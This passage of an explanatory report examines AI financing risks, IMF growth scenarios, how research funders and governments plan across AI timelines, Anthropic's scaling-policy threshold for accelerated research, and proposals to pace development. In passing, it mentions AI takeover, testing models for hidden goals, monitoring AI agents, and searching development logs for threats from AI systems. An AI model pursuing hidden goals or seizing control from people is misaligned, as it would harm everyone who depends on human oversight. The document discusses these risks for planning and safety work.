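Financing is circular when a supplier gives money to its customer. Nvidia, for example, has promised OpenAI a $30 billion investment and a further $105 billion for one of its data centres (Landymore, 2026, *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy*). OpenAI will spend much of that money on Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI got into difficulty, Nvidia could lose both its investment and a major customer. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 such deals made since 2023, which involved about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised revenue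 (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*).

The opacity comes partly from special purpose vehicles, which are separate companies set up to own a particular asset. One might borrow money to build a data centre and lease it to a hyperscaler, which guarantees some of the payments. The loan doesn't appear among the hyperscaler's debts, but if the data centre loses its value, the hyperscaler may have to pay anyway. Outsiders find it hard to add up these guarantees.

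That month, companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week, and prices then partly recovered. The Bank saw little effect on other markets and considers the UK financial system resilient. But it thinks a more severe fall might force large investors to sell government bonds and other assets to cover their losses.

A central bank can plan for AI companies defaulting on their debts without knowing when AI will automate research. Whether these companies earn enough to repay matters more to lenders, and rapid progress doesn't guarantee that they will. For example, if free models soon matched the best paid ones, AI would be more useful than ever, but the companies that had borrowed to build the paid models could fail.

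### How large a market correction might be

The IMF has published scenarios for both a disappointing AI boom and a stronger one. Its main forecast is for world growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). That forecast already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate.

| Published | Assumptions | Effect compared with the main forecast |
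|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | AI share prices fall moderately and credit becomes tighter | World growth is 0.4 percentage points lower |
| October 2026 | Companies reverse their AI investment, and households spend less because their shares have lost value | By 2028, world GDP is up to 0.4% lower, investment 1.3% lower and consumption 0.6% lower |
| October 2026 | Companies build more than expected, and AI raises productivity sooner and by more | By 2029, world GDP is 0.6% higher |

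The January scenario comes from *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (Adrian and Gourinchas, 2026), which adds that losses would be larger if investment fell more sharply. The October figures come from two Chinese news reports. *IMF答一财：AI概念股若遭抛售恐殃及实体经济* (葛, 2026) gives those for the downturn, and *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (中国证券报, 2026) gives those for the stronger boom.

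The October downturn is milder than a complete end to AI investment would be. The world invests roughly $30 trillion a year in everything from housing to machinery, so a fall of 1.3% is about $400 billion, less than half of current spending on AI chips and data centres. The figures are also global averages. Stock markets in the richer Asian economies move most closely with AI shares. European markets follow AI shares less closely, but European investors could still lose money if they have bought a lot of American technology shares since 2022.

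The IMF's Athanasios Vamvakidis told reporters that public debts would leave governments little room to spend more in a downturn, and that central banks will keep concentrating on inflation unless the shock pushes prices down. The IMF also tested banks against an AI-led fall in markets combined with an energy shock, higher inflation and rising bond yields. *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险* (后, 2026) reports that most banks came through, but a sizeable share proved vulnerable.

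The stronger boom depends on productivity gains that nobody can yet estimate well. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) finds estimates that range from modest to transformative. It forecasts that AI will raise near-term growth mainly through investment in AI, which a market correction would remove.

### Whether a loss of funding could stop progress

Marcus expects investors to abandon generative AI because its makers can't earn enough. If investors left while the models were still improving, progress would probably slow sharply, but a complete stop would take several years of low spending.

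The leading companies could operate for some time without new investors. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to Forlini's source. If all of that is cash, it would cover almost three years of losses at the 2026 rate. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion was well above the nearly $10 billion it spent on compute. The $81 billion from its public offering would pay for about two years of compute at the third-quarter rate, but only six months if the yearly bill quadrupled. The main hyperscalers are profitable and could keep building from their own earnings, though more slowly.

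The chips already installed would also keep working. If an AI company went bankrupt, its creditors would sell or rent out its computers, and competitors might get them cheaply. After the telecoms crash of 2001, internet companies similarly benefited from fibre-optic cable whose original owners had failed.

Halving orders for AI compute would probably slow progress. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Suppose it triples again to 100 units, of which 67 are new, and buyers then halve their orders to about 33 units a year. The stock would grow by a third in the next year instead of tripling. Under the proportional rule that Whitfill and colleagues proposed, a task time horizon that had been doubling every four months would then double about every 15 months, growing 1.7-fold in a year instead of eightfold.

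That would be a severe slowdown, though models would still be improving. It would get worse each year that orders stayed at 33 units, because the same number of new chips would add proportionally less to a growing stock. The calculation leaves out new algorithms and AI's own contribution to research, which could make the slowdown milder. It also assumes that companies divide their compute as before. In a funding crisis, they might use more of it to serve paying customers and less for research, which would make the slowdown worse.

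Circular financing, in which suppliers invest in the AI companies that buy from them, is the main reason to fear something closer to stagnation. If OpenAI cancelled orders, its suppliers would earn less and might cut their investments in other AI companies, which would then have to cut their orders too. Companies would find it harder to survive a bad year if their investors, suppliers and customers were also in trouble.

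### Ways to limit the loss

An AI company can reduce its risk by **building in stages**. In the worked example, it could order capacity for threefold growth and pay $4 billion to reserve land, power and a place in the queue for further capacity. If demand grew tenfold and the extra capacity arrived halfway through the year, the company would make $22 billion. If demand only tripled, it would make $8 billion. The expected profit is $19.2 billion, which is more than it would be if the company ordered for fivefold growth at the start, and there is no chance of ruin. Builders and chipmakers take on part of the risk, because they may keep capacity free for an order that never comes. If demand booms, the AI company loses half a year of extra sales.

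**Shorter contracts** move the risk of unneeded compute from the tenant to the data centre's owner. Suppose a company rents $20 billion of compute a year but needs only half. Under a five-year contract, it wastes $50 billion. Under a one-year contract, it wastes $10 billion and then cuts its order, and the owner has to find another tenant. If the owner can't find one, its lenders may lose money too. Owners therefore charge more for short contracts. At a 25% premium, the company would pay an extra $5 billion a year for flexibility it might never use. If the tenant provides a guarantee, it takes back the risk, which is one reason the Bank of England worries about guarantees that outsiders can't see.

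**Reusable sites** limit the owner's loss if the first tenant fails. Another AI company or an ordinary cloud provider could use the buildings and grid connections, which last for decades, whereas AI chips lose their value within years. Reuse offers less protection if the whole industry retreats, because many owners will look for new tenants at once and rents will fall.

A company that assumes a shorter life for its chips reports losses sooner, though it doesn't prevent them. If it pays $60 billion for chips and expects them to last six years, it records a cost of $10 billion a year. If it expects three years, it records $20 billion a year and reports lower profits. If the chips turn out to be obsolete after three years, a company that assumed six still values them at $30 billion in its accounts when they are nearly worthless, and its shareholders learn that past profits were overstated. Lenders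 can protect themselves by requiring repayment before the chips are likely to lose their value.

### How firms that buy AI can plan

Most firms have to decide how far to reorganise around AI without knowing how good it will become. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) offers four scenarios for 2030, which combine fast or gradual AI progress with a workforce that is or isn't ready to use it. The last column below gives an example of what a firm could test against each scenario.

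| Scenario | AI progress | Workforce ready? | What a firm could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Progress | Fast | Yes | Whether it can reorganise before new competitors take its customers |
| Age of Displacement | Fast | No | Whether it keeps enough skilled people to check AI's work |
| Co-Pilot Economy | Gradual | Yes | Whether AI pays for itself by helping existing staff |
| Stalled Progress | Gradual | No | Whether it can cut AI spending without disrupting its work |

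Training staff to use and check AI is useful in all four scenarios. Dismissing a whole department because AI is expected to replace it soon makes sense only if progress is fast, and rehiring experienced people can take years. A firm could instead let AI take over work as employees leave, and speed this up once the AI has passed tests on the firm's own tasks.

Firms also face a smaller version of the AI companies' purchasing decision. Suppose a firm uses AI that costs $1 million a year and can get a 20% discount by signing for three years, for a total of $2.4 million. If prices halve each year, paying year by year would cost $1.75 million. If investors stop subsidising AI and the price doubles after the first year, paying year by year would cost $5 million. The long contract seems to protect the firm against a loss of investor funding, but a supplier that went bankrupt might not honour it.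 A firm that can switch between suppliers has some protection in both cases.

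## How research funders and governments plan for different rates of progress

A research funder that misjudges the pace of AI progress can pay for work that arrives too late, or that fixes problems in a kind of AI nobody uses any more. Timing is especially hard in AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because researchers have to finish before the most dangerous systems arrive.

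### Which research suits which pace

If AI takes over AI research within two years, a doctoral student who starts today will finish too late to help. The most useful projects in that case are those that companies can apply to current systems within about a year, such as monitoring AI agents, testing models for hidden goals and protecting models against theft.

If progress takes a decade or more, that student could be running a research group by the time it matters. Slow progress also favours basic theory and alternatives to current methods, because today's language models rely on a design less than ten years old and the leading systems of 2036 may work quite differently. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two more examples of slow investments: building up safety research in China, and supporting politicians in junior offices, who may need years to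 reach powerful ones.

If AI progress plateaued, the flaws of existing AI would matter more than the dangers of much stronger AI. Funders would get more from work on reliability and from studies of how hospitals, schools and firms can use AI well. Research into new architectures (the basic designs of AI models) would also become more valuable, since a new architecture might end the plateau. For safety funders, this research would have a drawback, because success would bring back the risks that the plateau had postponed.

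Some safety researchers think long-term theory keeps much of its value even if AI advances quickly, because automated researchers could finish what people had started. Others reply that half-finished theory is worth far less than finished theory, and that working on it takes time away from work on existing systems.

### A portfolio with invented numbers

A funder can compare these options by multiplying the probability of each path by the value of an extra dollar on that path. Suppose it has $100 million and gives a 20% chance to fast progress, 60% to slow progress and 20% to a plateau. It chooses the best projects first, so each extra dollar on a path achieves less than the one before:

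expected value of an extra dollar = probability × v / (millions already spent on that path)

Here v measures how valuable work on a path is if that path occurs. Let v be 6 for fast progress, where the danger is greater and few other people are prepared, and 1 for the other two. The best split is then $60 million, $30 million and $10 million:

- **Fast:** 20% × 6/60 = 0.02
- **Slow:** 60% × 1/30 = 0.02
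- **Plateau:** 20% × 1/10 = 0.02

An extra dollar is worth the same in every scenario, so the funder can't gain by moving money between them. Most of the budget goes to fast progress, although it is only a third as likely as slow progress. Each row below changes one assumption and gives the best split in millions of dollars.

| Change | Fast | Slow | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 10 |
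| Work for the fast path is no more valuable than other work | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| The chance of fast progress is 5%, and of slow progress 75% | 24 | 60 | 16 |
| Other funders already spend $60 million on the fast path | 36 | 48 | 16 |
| Projects for the fast path can use only $40 million in time | 40 | 45 | 15 |

If there are no other funders and projects can use any amount of money, a funder should spend more than half its budget on a path with a 20% chance only if work on that path is more than four times as valuable as work on the others. The work has to be more than nine times as valuable if the chance is 10%, and more than 19 times if it is 5%. A funder that considers short timelines the most dangerous can therefore still have good reason to spend most of its money on other timelines.

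The example assumes that each project helps on only one path. But a monitoring tool built in a hurry may still be useful in 2035, while a training course that ends in 2031 would finish too late to help if AI takes over research in 2027. This is a reason to spend somewhat more on the fast path than the table implies.

### The dispute over concentrating on short timelines

Safety researchers who want to concentrate on short timelines argue that few others are preparing for them and that the risk is higher if AI advances quickly. They also know which companies, methods and governments will matter in 2027, so they can aim their work more precisely than for 2040. They can switch to slower projects if AI takes longer, but if it arrives early, it will be too late to start the urgent work.

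The last argument is weak for projects that can't be hurried. A research field that needs ten years to grow has to be started before its founders know whether they have ten years. The risk of an early deadline also reduces the value of long projects less than people often assume. Someone who gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years should cut the expected value of a five-year project by about a fifth. The best project is often several times better than the next best, so it can remain the best choice after that cut.

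Longer timelines also give AI safety resources more time to grow. Forethought notes that the effective altruism movement, which supports much AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be two to six times as large after eight years. But governments and other funders would probably be supporting this work by then too, so each dollar might achieve less.

Forethought adds that preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is worth more if the future that follows is good. Both sides had mostly neglected this. Two contributors estimated how good that future would be if AI fully automated AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045, and both rated 2035 highest. They thought automation by 2027 was more likely to leave a handful of people with nearly all the power, and automation by 2045 was more likely to give authoritarian governments control.

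On these estimates, preventing a takeover is worth 29% or 54% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. If the two dates were equally likely, a researcher should concentrate on 2027 only if that work would reduce the risk at least 1.29 or 1.54 times as much as work aimed at 2035. If 2035 were twice as likely, the work on 2027 would have to reduce the risk about 2.6 or 3.1 times as much.

Forethought concludes that experienced people who can start at once should probably focus on short timelines, while funders should aim closer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two because that leaves no time to train staff or start organisations. A slower transition might also let funders pay for large amounts of AI labour on safety research while people could still control the AI. Forethought tentatively favours even later dates for work on how society should use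 advanced AI, as opposed to work on preventing a takeover.

The contributors call their numbers guesses and say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. The note's practical point about spending is stronger than its estimates, and it has become more pressing since Forethought published the note in January. Forecasters now think automation in 2027 is more likely, which makes preparing for it more valuable, but a grant made today has less time to produce results before then.

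### How UK departments test policies

GO-Science recommends three ways for UK departments to use its five scenarios. In backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that could lead there. In a stress test, they check a policy against each scenario to find where it fails. They can also add a shock to a scenario, such as agreed safety checks failing because nobody can test a general-purpose system on every possible use.

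The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios to health and social care. It wanted to know how Britain would deploy and govern highly capable AI, so it assumed such systems would exist and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. It interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI specialists about the risks in each. This is a good way to find the pressures that fast progress would create, but it can hide how much a plan depends on fast progress.

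In a hypothetical plan, a health service halves its yearly intake of trainee radiologists from 400 to 200, starting in 2027, and spends the savings on AI that reads scans. Training takes about five years. If officials cut three intakes before they review the plan in 2030, hospitals will have 600 fewer new radiologists by 2034.

| | Slow Burn | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|
| AI in 2030 | Good at well-defined tasks, but people still have to step in from time to time | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
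| Conditions | Public opposition deters some uses in healthcare, and many AI start-ups collapse in 2028 | The public gets systems about six months behind the best, and people approve AI advice they struggle to understand |
| Effect on the plan | Hospitals still need the 600 radiologists and can't train replacements for five years | Hospitals need fewer people to read scans, but may have too few who can tell when the AI is wrong |

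The plan fails in both futures, for different reasons. If officials didn't consider Slow Burn, they could easily miss the more ordinary danger, a shortage of doctors. A better plan would keep the intake at 400 until AI had read scans in British hospitals for a year and missed no more cancers than radiologists do. It would also keep some radiologists practised at reading scans without AI, and let hospitals change suppliers. If AI advanced quickly, the health service would have trained some doctors it didn't need, but retraining a surplus radiologist takes less time than training a new one.

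### Actions to take now and actions that wait for a trigger

Keeping skilled staff and being able to change suppliers are useful however fast AI improves. Cutting recruitment makes sense only after certain evidence arrives, so officials do better to choose in advance which observable event would trigger it.

Similarly, Sarma and colleagues want governments to invest in innovation continuously, whatever timelines they expect, but to adjust workforce policy in response to observed job losses and productivity changes. They also suggest two signs that any plan assuming slow progress should be revised: AI that completes multiweek software projects on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research.

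The software trigger shows why the wording has to be exact. Agents had already completed one such project, a C compiler, by early 2026, but in November METR still put the best public models' 50% task time horizon at only 27 hours. AI has already met the trigger if one success on a precisely specified project is enough, but not if it has to succeed on half of all such projects. A usable trigger needs a success rate, a set of tasks and someone with the authority to decide.

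A plan has to leave enough time to act. A government can raise unemployment payments within weeks, so it can wait for signs of job losses. But it may need years to train people to inspect AI systems, so it has to start before it knows whether it will need them. Sarma and colleagues warn that if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s, yearly assessments will be too slow.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

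Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a trigger for the automation of AI research. Anthropic can meet it in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Alternatively, Anthropic could "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, under these conditions:

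- The new rate is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in a year.

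In a filing on 2 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon meet this threshold. Four days later, Cotra argued that it already had, based on METR's findings about the company. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it announced in another filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

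The forecast therefore triggered a commitment under the policy, which now calls on Anthropic to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search those logs for threats, including threats from AI systems. Anthropic also has to examine its models' behaviour systematically, get better at finding ways around its own safeguards and submit its risk reports to at least one outside reviewer. It said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

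Acting on a forecast has a clear advantage because test scores lag behind the research that produces them. Suppose new security measures take six months to install, and test results show a doubling three months after it begins. A company that waits for the results will have the measures in place nine months late, while one that acts on a forecast six months ahead will have them in place on time. Anthropic has admitted that it once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

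The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts but couldn't publish them. If a company's commitments depend on its own unpublished forecast, it can postpone them by changing the forecast. It could reduce this problem by giving the forecast to an outside evaluator in advance and publishing it later.

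Once the threshold is met, the policy requires Anthropic to delay in only two situations: when it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. It argues that if one careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

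Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to reducing its own risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI prefers honesty about these constraints to promises a company won't keep, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic originally hoped that reaching such thresholds would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. An announcement in a share prospectus is a poor way to persuade them. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

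### Proposals to slow AI development

Several proposals would slow the whole industry instead. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call.

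Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out possible legislation. Leading developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host independent evaluators. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

A simple calculation shows how much the waiting period would slow progress. Suppose the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one does. During the wait, the company can still work with the old model, so the delay is

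delay = waiting period × (1 − 1/s)

This holds as long as the company wouldn't finish the next model during the wait. A 90-day wait would delay research by 15 days if the new model made research 1.2 times as fast, 45 days if it made research twice as fast, and 81 days if it made research ten times as fast. The rule would hardly matter if AI contributed little to research, and would slow companies most if AI contributed a lot. It would therefore be a fairly light precaution against wrong forecasts.

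Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The term means that established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. The charge is partly fair, because testing and paperwork take a smaller share of a large company's revenue. It applies less well to the waiting period, which would slow the leading companies most. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, wants an industry-wide pause, which goes well beyond Amodei's plan.

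Critics can also point to Anthropic's position. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's October filing that it will host evaluators even if other companies don't, but will accept the other limits only if they apply to the whole industry. The filing also presents AI that helps to improve AI as the core of Anthropic's business, without which the company would lose to its rivals. Amodei can consistently ask for a law that binds every company while racing until it passes, but Anthropic's behaviour will do little to slow AI unless the law passes.

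### Forecasts that depend on the response to them

A forecast of fast AI progress can make governments more likely to slow that progress. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of automating AI research in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown and a 20% chance with one. If governments have a 10% chance of imposing a slowdown, the overall probability is 56%. If the forecast alarms them and raises the chance of a slowdown to 50%, the overall probability falls to 40%. But if forecasters then publish 40%, governments may relax, which would raise the probability again.

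Forecasts can also speed up the progress they predict. A company that expects its rivals to automate research in 2027 may buy more chips and take fewer precautions, which brings the date forward. A single published probability does not show these effects. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional forecasts, such as how a timeline would change under a particular policy. An official deciding whether to support a slowdown would learn much more from a forecast that it would cut the probability from 60% to 20% than from a single figure of 40%.

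Conditional forecasts can also be scored more fairly. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumed no deliberate slowdown. If governments slow AI development and no such researcher appears that year, the outcome will not test the forecast, though many people will say it was wrong. Forecasters should say in advance what would count as a slowdown and how long a delay they would expect it to cause, so that a slowdown can't be used to excuse any failed forecast.
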